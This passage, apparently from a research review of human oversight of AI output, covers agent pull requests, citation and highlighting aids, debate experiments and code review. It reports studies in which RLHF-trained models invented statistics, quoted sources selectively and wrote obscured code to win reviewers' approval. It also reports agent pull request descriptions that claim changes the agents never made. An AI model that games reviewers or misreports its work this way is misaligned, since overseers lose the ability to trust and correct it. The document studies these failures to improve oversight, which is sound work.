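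Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions did not match the code changes and 80.0% of the others. Much of the gap comes from one agent, Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and had only 8 of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. The association held after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but a rejection does not show that the reviewer noticed the mismatch. Some of these pull requests were probably abandoned jobs that any reviewer would have turned down, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers of unfinished work such as "[WIP]".

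Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favorable conclusion from the same collection of pull requests. They compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They measured similarity with CodeBERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is the closest match. Agents also scored slightly higher on other measures, and Ogenrwot and Businge judged the agents' descriptions generally consistent with their edits.

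The two results are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests, which excludes 291 of the 406 mismatches that Gong and colleagues found, because projects never accepted those pull requests. A description can also be about the same subject as its diff and still be false. For example, "Adds a check for empty input" is about the same subject as a diff that almost adds one. No agent's pull request scored below 0.72 with CodeBERT, so even the worst descriptions looked fairly similar to their diffs. Gong and colleagues tried using a similar measure, with a different model, to detect mismatches, but only about 8% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

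Agents' descriptions are usually about the right thing, and a small share are plainly wrong. It is still unknown how many contain one false sentence among several true ones, the error a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss.

A more structured description might make a pull request easier to check, but a fast response is poor evidence that it did. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses. OpenAI's Codex was the only one of the five agents that often used headings and lists. Projects merged 82.6% of its pull requests, the highest rate of the five, and the median time from opening to closing was 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute. That is hardly enough time to compare a description with a diff. Codex also made smaller changes, and some users may have reviewed the code before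 they opened the pull request.

### Links from claims to sources

The most common remedy for unsupported statements is a citation, ideally one that opens the exact passage. A prototype that Farzi and colleagues built for lawyers also checks for omissions. A language model extracts the key facts from a transcript of testimony, each with its page and line numbers. A model then compares the summary with that list and marks each fact as present, partly present or missing. The lawyer can click a citation to jump to the testimony and can see the missing facts as possible additions.

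The prototype also rates whether each citation is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it. The citation for the $10 million "life insurance policy" passed on accuracy and coverage but failed on sufficiency. Partial support like this is easy to miss because the passage confirms the most striking part of the sentence. A lawyer who clicked through would have found $10 million in the cited passage and might well have moved on.

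Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with lawyers, so its effect on how many errors they catch and how long they take is unknown. They cite an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust in summaries and cut their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts caught more errors, since people who trust a summary more may edit it less even when it is wrong. Caution is also warranted because Magesh and colleagues, whom Farzi and colleagues also cite, found that leading AI tools for legal research made up content more than 17% of the time, despite retrieving real documents to base their answers on.

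Links let a reader check a claim by reading a few lines instead of searching a transcript, but somebody still has to follow them. If a summary has 20 cited claims and one is unsupported, a reader who opens 5 citations at random has a 25% chance of opening the bad one. The other 15 claims can look checked just because they have citations. The source sidebar described earlier carries the same risk. Developers can also link the statements in an agent's report to steps in its trace, with similar benefits and limits.

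### Figures tied to data fields

Numbers drawn from structured data can be linked to the exact field they came from. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models write text from data such as the statistics of a basketball game. The model writes a reference to the field that holds a figure, such as the home team's points, instead of copying the figure itself. A program then replaces the reference with the value, and a reader who hovers over the number can see its field.

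With this method the model can't miscopy 112 points as 121, because it refers to a data field instead of typing the number. But it can still refer to the wrong field, such as the visitors' points in a sentence about the home team. The sentence will then be false even though the number is in the data. The reader can catch this by looking at the field's name, which is quicker than searching a table for 112 and finding it in two places.

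In the researchers' test with users, people checked text with these references about 20% faster. A reviewer could use the time saved to check more claims, but faster checking does not by itself mean that reviewers catch a higher share of errors. The method also needs data that is already in labelled fields, which a deposition or a doctor's conversation with a patient does not provide. The references cover only the values, so a model could link every figure correctly and still call a two-point win "comfortable" or leave out the injury that decided the game.

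### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting has a different purpose, which is to show readers with limited time where to look. MIT and the consulting company Accenture tested it with Accenture research professionals. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), written by an Accenture executive, gives the number of participants as 140. The fullest account of the test is MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

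Each participant wrote two executive summaries of company profiles, using text from ChatGPT as a starting point, and had 70 hours to hand them in. The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the text. One had no highlighting. Another marked doubtful statements in orange and listed below the text, in blue, information from the prompt that the output had left out. The third did both and also marked in purple the statements that matched the prompt and other sources.

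| Highlighting | Omissions detected | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | |
| Doubtful statements and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Doubtful statements, omissions and matching statements | 48% | 43% longer in the first task, 61% in the second |

The improvement in handling omissions is the largest effect of any remedy discussed here, but it is less impressive than it looks because the blue text listed what was missing. Even with that list, participants dealt with only about half of the omissions. They may have judged some unimportant, or they may not have read to the end.

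For false statements, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. In the first task, the group without highlighting missed 31% more errors than the groups with it, and in the second, 10% more. These percentages are relative, and the article doesn't report what share of the errors each group caught, so readers can't tell whether the groups missed most of them or only a few.

Marking matching statements in purple seems not to have been worthwhile. People took much longer with it and did not detect more omissions, although the difference between 48% and 54% could easily be chance, since a typical group had fewer than 50 people. Purple text gives readers more to interpret in the passages that need the least attention.

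The researchers used software and human judgment to prepare the highlights for a tool that did not yet exist. A real tool would miss some errors and flag some correct statements. Readers may take the absence of orange highlighting as a sign that someone has checked the text. The experiment included some unhighlighted errors to test attention, but the article does not report separately how many of them each group found. If highlighting made readers miss more errors in unmarked passages, a tool that flagged only half the errors might do little good overall.

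Someone who knew the answers had highlighted them, so the highlights also gave readers extra information. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a good hint than for the value of colour. A plain list of doubtful claims might have worked just as well.

Afterwards, people in all three groups agreed to about the same extent that they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Gosline interprets this as overconfidence. A simpler interpretation is that highlighting helped people with the text in front of them but didn't teach them much. Their finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so anything missing from its draft may well have been missing from theirs too.

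### Omissions that no tool lists

Each of these tools compares the summary with a cited passage, a data field, a prompt or a list of extracted facts. Citations and data fields start from what the summary contains, so they cannot reveal an omission. The blue list in the Accenture experiment could reveal one only if the prompt had mentioned the missing point. The prototype for depositions can reveal more omissions because its list comes from the whole transcript, but a language model writes that list and can leave things out too. If the summary misses 20% of the important facts, the list misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 2% of the facts. Their mistakes are probably related, though, because the prototype used two models from the same company, Anthropic, to write and evaluate the summaries, and both could overlook an admission that the witness made in passing.

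A reader can find some of these gaps by choosing passages from the source and looking for them in the summary. Suppose a transcript contains three important points, far apart, that the summary leaves out. Someone who reads a random tenth of the transcript has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of coming across at least one. Reading half, or about 75 pages, would raise that to about 88%.

Even a full reading covers only the source that the model received. If nobody uploaded a deposition in which another witness contradicted the testimony, a summary that is complete and faithful to its source could still mislead the lawyer about the case. To discover the omission, the lawyer would have to ask which documents the model was given.

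## Text optimised to win approval

A summary can mislead its reader by accident. RLHF can make misleading text more common, because raters can only reward what looks right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse. *True correctness* is what the developer wants, such as a program that works on every valid input. *Human judgement* is the verdict of a particular reviewer with limited time. The *trained reward* is a score from an automatic stand-in for that reviewer, usually a reward model that developers fit to past ratings. Developers use a stand-in because having a person rate every output during training would cost too much. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model will probably overlook it too, and training will do little to remove it.

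Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and reviewers approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. The model could raise its overall approval rate to 77.5% by answering three-quarters of the questions correctly. It could also reach 77.5% while still answering only half correctly, if its wrong answers became convincing enough for reviewers to approve 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to find.

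### Reviewers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the question-answering task, 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide and could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading, so they had to search for the relevant part. In the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to judge a Python solution to an algorithm puzzle, and could write and run their own tests. Nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

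The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one based on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in its set. They chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

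| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | Wrong verdicts of either kind, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

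True correctness barely improved, so a rough calculation can treat it as constant. On that assumption, each extra approval of a wrong program adds one approval and one wrong verdict, while each extra approval of a correct program adds one approval and removes one wrong verdict. Approvals of programs rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first row, the same reasoning implies that approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5. The reviewers had become worse at telling right from wrong, which is more serious than becoming lenient.

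Reviewers tried at least as hard after the model's training as before it. Those checking answers used their full three minutes in both cases, and those checking programs took slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong outputs got through

The question-answering model invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence supported the model's chosen answer. One argument about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, and a reviewer cited the "statement and statistics" as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even a reviewer who looked them up. Its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Before RLHF, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by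 defending the other, which revealed the error. A consistent argument is also easier to follow, so processing fluency may have added to the effect.

Programs became harder to read after RLHF. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the reviewer's first test, and its clear structure made the fault easy to find. The trained model also made fewer mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. Reviewers often looked for these mistakes first, but a program without them can still be wrong.

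None of this requires the model to intend to deceive. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness instead, the false acceptance rate rose much less, which supports their explanation that flaws in the reward caused most of the problem. But developers can reward true correctness only where they have an answer key or thorough tests. Training against a verifier is one attempt to approximate this reward in other cases.

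Reviewers accepted a smaller share of wrong programs than of wrong arguments, but the study doesn't show that code is safer to review than prose. The programmers had relevant training and more than three times as long, and they could run the programs they were judging. The programs also came from a different model, trained with a different reward, and the study didn't compare the same content in both forms.

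The results are partly out of date, since both models were far weaker than those in use in 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the work with human reviewers and a much stronger model. The nearest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression). These results cover ratings and wording but don't include a detection rate.

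### Persuasion with large numbers of claims

Persuasion experiments go further and reward text for changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with AI models trying to change their opinion on a political issue. The most effective of eight strategies, filling the conversation with facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

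The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also had models write at least 12 versions of each reply and used a reward model to pick the one most likely to persuade. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

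Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of good ones. Even so, the output is harder to check. The most persuasive combinations of model and method produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is about four times as many claims to verify, with between six and seven inaccurate instead of about one.

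*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence over a control conversation, while canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

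Much of the advantage depended on how much the AI could write. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while debaters sent about 54 words after a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit reduced the content as well as changing its form, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

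People can change their opinion without missing an error, since they may be persuaded by true claims, or notice a false one and find the other 36 convincing. The conversations were about policies, which have no agreed correct answers, and participants were not there to check facts. The most relevant result for oversight is that the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that people rarely notice false claims in ordinary conversation. But someone can spot a mistake without suspecting a lie, and a reviewer with sources and instructions to look for errors might do much better.

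### A model's explanation or the source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. One group saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Another saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. This comes closer than most studies to comparing two forms of the same content, though the explanation left out most of the detail and added the verdict.

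People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They were also much faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minutes per claim compared with 2.5 with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the averages don't show how people did on those.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
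|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Source passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong verdict 35% of the time, which is worse than they would have done with no help. When they caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. Self-contradiction became rarer after RLHF in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so readers may find this clue less often in text from models with more RLHF.

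People who saw the passages along with the explanation still did worse when the explanation was wrong than people who saw only the passages (43% against 54%). They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they hadn't simply skipped the passages, but the verdict may have influenced how they read them. With only 16 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Sensitivity barely rose, from about 0.74 to 0.76, so people had mostly become more suspicious. With the source passages, sensitivity was somewhat higher, at about 0.91.

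The best choice depends on how often the model is right and which errors matter. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, reviewers would reach more correct verdicts with a single explanation than with the passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. A reviewer whose main job is to catch rare wrong answers would still do better with the passages, despite the extra time and false alarms.

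### One-sided advice or a debate

Presenting two opposing explanations is a simple version of *debate*, an oversight method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge picks one. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign. In most experiments, the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

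The strongest results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The AI debaters and consultants could read the stories, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Both formats had a 900-word limit, so the difference was not due to debate giving judges more to read.

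Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model preferred. AI judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Optimising for approval may therefore be less harmful when an equally able opponent can object. The judge still needs evidence it can trust, because without verified quotations a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

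Other experiments have produced weaker or mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people with questions from the same collection. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text.

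*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic one-sided advice. All 192 participants questioned a chatbot whose own answers were right for three out of four questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

| Questions and judges | Without help | After one-sided advice | After both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
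| Hidden stories, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Hidden stories, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, people | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known developments, people | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Law, medicine and an invented language, people | 55% | 69% | 73% |

Where the first column has two figures, they are the starting points of the one-sided group and the debate group. The rise from 41% to 58% in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is statistically significant, but it started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply that the group had about 90 judges, too few to show that 58% is better than guessing. Debate may have made people doubt wrong first impressions without enabling them to find the right answer reliably.

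In the last row, the difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance, and neither group beat the 75% that the chatbot scored alone. But people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This fits the experiment by Si and colleagues, where hearing both sides helped most when the model's own answer was wrong. The result also shows why consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Following an adviser that is wrong half the time is no better than tossing a coin, but simply following one that is right 75% of the time can beat careful judgement.

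Letting people look things up did not solve this problem. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

Developers who replace human judges with AI models can't assume that debate will make those judges more accurate either. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Before reading the debate, both models were already right far more often than the human judges, so there were fewer wrong answers it could correct and more right answers it could change.

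## Code changes shown as diffs

Programmers usually check a change by reading a diff instead of the whole program. A diff shows the edited lines, usually with about three unchanged lines on either side of each edit. If an AI agent edits 20 lines of a 100,000-line project, the reviewer may have only 50 lines to read, but the edits can break code that the diff doesn't show.

### What a small diff shows and hides

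Suppose an online shop's software stores discounts as percentages, and an AI agent changes them to fractions. The agent edits two files, and the reviewer sees this:

```diff
  pricing.py
  def discount(customer):
      if customer.level >= 5:
-         return 25
+         return 0.25
      return 0

  checkout.py
- total = price * (1 - discount(customer) / 100)
+ total = price * (1 - discount(customer))
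```

A minus sign marks a line that the agent removed, and a plus sign marks one that it added. The two edits fit together, and the checkout still takes 25% off for the shop's best customers. But a third file, which prepares invoices, contains this line:

```
total = price * (1 - discount(customer) / 100)
```

The agent didn't edit that line, so the diff doesn't show it. The line was correct before the change and is wrong now. A customer who should pay $150 for a $200 order will get an invoice for $199.50. To find the bug, the reviewer has to wonder what else uses `discount` and search the project.

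A missing call can be harder to find because there is no faulty line to search for. Suppose the agent also adds a function that closes an account by deleting the customer's record. Every older function that deletes a customer first calls `cancel_subscription`, but the new one doesn't, so the shop keeps charging people who have left. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know about the extra step already or think to compare the new function with an older one.

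Tests can settle some of these questions with little effort. A test that checks for an invoice of $150 would fail as soon as the agent made the change, even if the reviewer never thought about invoices. Without such a test, every test in the project could pass with the bug in place. A test of `discount` alone wouldn't help, because the agent would change the expected answer from 25 to 0.25 along with the code. Passing a few simple tests is also weak evidence when training has rewarded a model for passing such tests, as in the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues.

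The reviewer can't tell from tests whether the shop meant the discount to be 25%, and needs a source outside the code. The obvious source is the pull request's description, but some descriptions list changes that the agent never made.

### What reviewers find

About 75% of review comments in classic studies concerned maintainability, such as readability, naming and structure, rather than bugs, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of replacing human inspection with coding agents, cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft. They concluded that code reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and were mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Reviewers also rarely discuss security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024).

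The mix of comments doesn't show how many bugs reviewers miss. Suppose a change contains 30 badly chosen names and 2 bugs, and a reviewer comments on half the names and both bugs. Then 15 of the 17 comments, or about 88%, concern maintainability, even though the reviewer caught every bug.

Planted bugs give a better measure. The Java change in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order contained two of them. In a discount function, a comment promised 10% off to customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. Elsewhere, a missing "break" statement doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. Of the 106 participants, 49% found the first bug, 47% found the second, and 28% found neither. Both bugs were in the code on display, so hidden context can't explain why participants missed them.

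Reviewers find far more security flaws when someone tells them to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line Java change to review, which let users register for a website. The code wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file if a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm attackers have long been able to defeat. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four sets of instructions.

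| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The security instructions raised the detection rate for the two flaws together from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. That is a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. Braz and colleagues report that the instructions made people eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it.

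Everyone saw the same code, so many of the people doing an ordinary review could probably have found the flaws they missed. One said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", which fits the high share of comments about maintainability. Three said that finding the weak algorithm wasn't their responsibility.

Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction, although both had items covering the two flaws. Many reviewers who had only the instruction and missed the weak algorithm, MD5, blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, and a checklist question about weak algorithms can't help much if the reviewer doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

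These detection rates don't show whether the instruction also led to more false alarms. And since the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code, they couldn't measure whether people looking for security flaws overlook ordinary bugs. An experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues describe, found that reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook bugs of other kinds, which is mildly reassuring. We also don't know how long the benefit lasts. Participants read the instruction once, before a single review, and a team that put the same sentence above every pull request might soon stop noticing it.

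### File order and the size of a change

Popular review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. File order had no significant effect on finding the missing "break". Later papers sometimes claim that reviewers are 64% more likely to find bugs in the first file, which confuses odds with probability and ignores the result for the missing "break".

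Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Later placement reduced detection of the discount bug more, perhaps because finding it meant comparing a comment with a condition, while an experienced programmer can recognise a missing "break" at a glance. With only one bug of each kind, this explanation is a guess. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought position had not affected whether they found the discount bug, so reviewers may not know to compensate for its effect.

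Records of real reviews show a similar but weak pattern. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, examined 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing software. Files lower in the list received fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.12. Listing the files with the most changed lines first would have put the files that received comments slightly nearer the top. This result may understate the benefit of that order, because the reviewers made their comments while looking at an alphabetical list.

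Fewer comments matter for oversight only if more bugs get through. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for a link between the two in 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each changing at least two files. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with about 8.7% lower odds of any given file receiving a comment. At that rate, a file in a 12-file change would have about 60% lower odds of a comment than a file in a 2-file change.

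To estimate how many bugs had got through review, they checked whether the next pull request to change each file fixed a bug in it. They identified fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the programmers' messages.

| Files in the pull request | Share of files with a bug fix next |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | More than 60% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 or more | More than 59% |

The share also rose with a file's position in the list, from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. These percentages are high partly because the researchers seem to have counted only files that someone later changed again. Both associations are weak. The association with size is 0.095 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

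Rahman and colleagues rightly warn teams against aiming for ten files. Their study is correlational. Nobody assigned changes to different sizes or files to different positions, so other differences between them could explain the results. A two-file change may be an urgent repair to code that often breaks and is likely to need another repair soon, however well someone reviews the first one. Large changes may include many mechanical edits, such as renaming a function, that don't need comments.

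Position has the same problem. Alphabetical order depends on file names, which are related to what files do. For example, a folder called "core" comes before one called "utils" and may hold more complicated code. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often programmers changed it. They also knew only the default order, and 57.6% of reviewers in their earlier survey said they navigated in some other way. Finally, a later fix may repair a bug that is older than the change under review.

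Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment. This is probably because difficult code attracts both comments and bugs, and presumably not because comments cause bugs. A comment about naming also does nothing to fix a logic error.

An experiment avoids these problems, but the best one available here is small. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 changed lines in seven files of a simple computer game. The changes added a new behaviour for one of the enemies, reorganised existing code, and contained three planted bugs. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, while the other half received the new behaviour and the reorganisation in separate pull requests.

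| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the change didn't help people find bugs, but it did reduce false alarms, from six to one. In one of the six, a reviewer objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Both groups reviewed the same code, so the study compares two forms of the same change. However, these counts are small, and the researchers ran several statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The change was also modest in size, so the result is weak evidence about changes of 2,000 lines. Di Biase and colleagues cite other work in which reviewers did better on smaller changes, and a study by Tao and Kim in which students completed review tasks better when the changes were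 separate.

### Rules that are missing from the code

Searching the project would have revealed the bug in the shop's invoices. Other errors break a rule that appears nowhere in the project, so even someone who read every line could miss them. Zietsman (2026) tested how AI reviewers handle such errors, using short Python functions with one planted bug each. The reviewers had five attempts at each function and were not told what it was supposed to do.

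The first five functions contained textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years at the turn of a century. Anthropic's Claude found all five bugs in every attempt. The next five functions were wrong only by the conventions of a profession. Claude found three of those bugs every time and a fourth in four out of five attempts. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between two dates with a straight line, where bond traders use a different curve. In all five attempts, Claude raised a plausible concern about whether the data were in order but declared the calculation correct, so a developer could easily have taken the review for a careful one.

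Zietsman then gave five more functions to coding tools from four companies. The table shows how many times out of five each tool found the bug.

| What the function did | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Google Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Found the "gas day" used in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checked a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
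| Calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Checked the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel function shows why these errors are hard to see. Under the aviation rule in the test, a jet must carry enough reserve fuel for 30 minutes and a piston aircraft enough for 45. The planted bug swapped the two numbers. The program still ran, its parts were consistent, and a longer reserve for a larger aircraft sounds sensible. In all five attempts, Claude presented the swapped numbers as the real rule. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because nothing in the code conflicted with the swapped numbers. Gemini's success suggests that a second model can help, but only if it happens to have learned the rule.

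When the rule is written next to the code, the reviewer only has to compare the two. Zietsman noticed this by accident, when comments in the second set of functions turned out to state the conventions, and reran the test with neutral descriptions in their place. Small hints also helped. Amazon Q's score on the function with the gas-day bug fell from 5 to 2 when Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the bug.

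Automated tests based on the rules caught every bug in all three sets, though this is less impressive because the tests targeted bugs whose location was already known. Zietsman describes the exercise as directional evidence. The bugs were few and chosen to illustrate an argument, and every function contained one, so the detection rates don't measure false alarms. The models date from March 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may have been trained on more published rules, but someone would still have to give them a company's private policy.

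Human reviewers depend on outside knowledge as well. In the study by Braz and colleagues, only one of the 33 people doing an ordinary review noticed the logged password. That person worked at a bank that sent staff emails warning about sensitive information in logs. Reviewers can also miss code that breaks a rule stated nearby. In the study by Fregnan and colleagues, a comment in the discount function stated the correct levels a few lines above the faulty condition, but half the reviewers missed the bug.

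### How people review AI-written code

AI has increased the amount of code awaiting review, and human comments have not kept up. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured this in public AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These figures exclude accounts that submit pull requests in bulk.

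Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, but the median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as before. If the total amount of code had grown by the same factor and reviewers had written as many comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of the earlier rate. This comparison is rough, because the median doesn't show how much the total grew, but it suggests that much of the fall could come from reviewers spreading a similar effort over more code.

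Fewer comments per line does not necessarily mean that more bugs get through, because the code may need less correction or an automated reviewer may have caught the simple problems first. It is also hard to separate AI-assisted changes from other changes reliably. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests and treat that as a minimum, so many of the "other" changes probably contain AI-written code too. This could be one reason the two rates fell by similar amounts.

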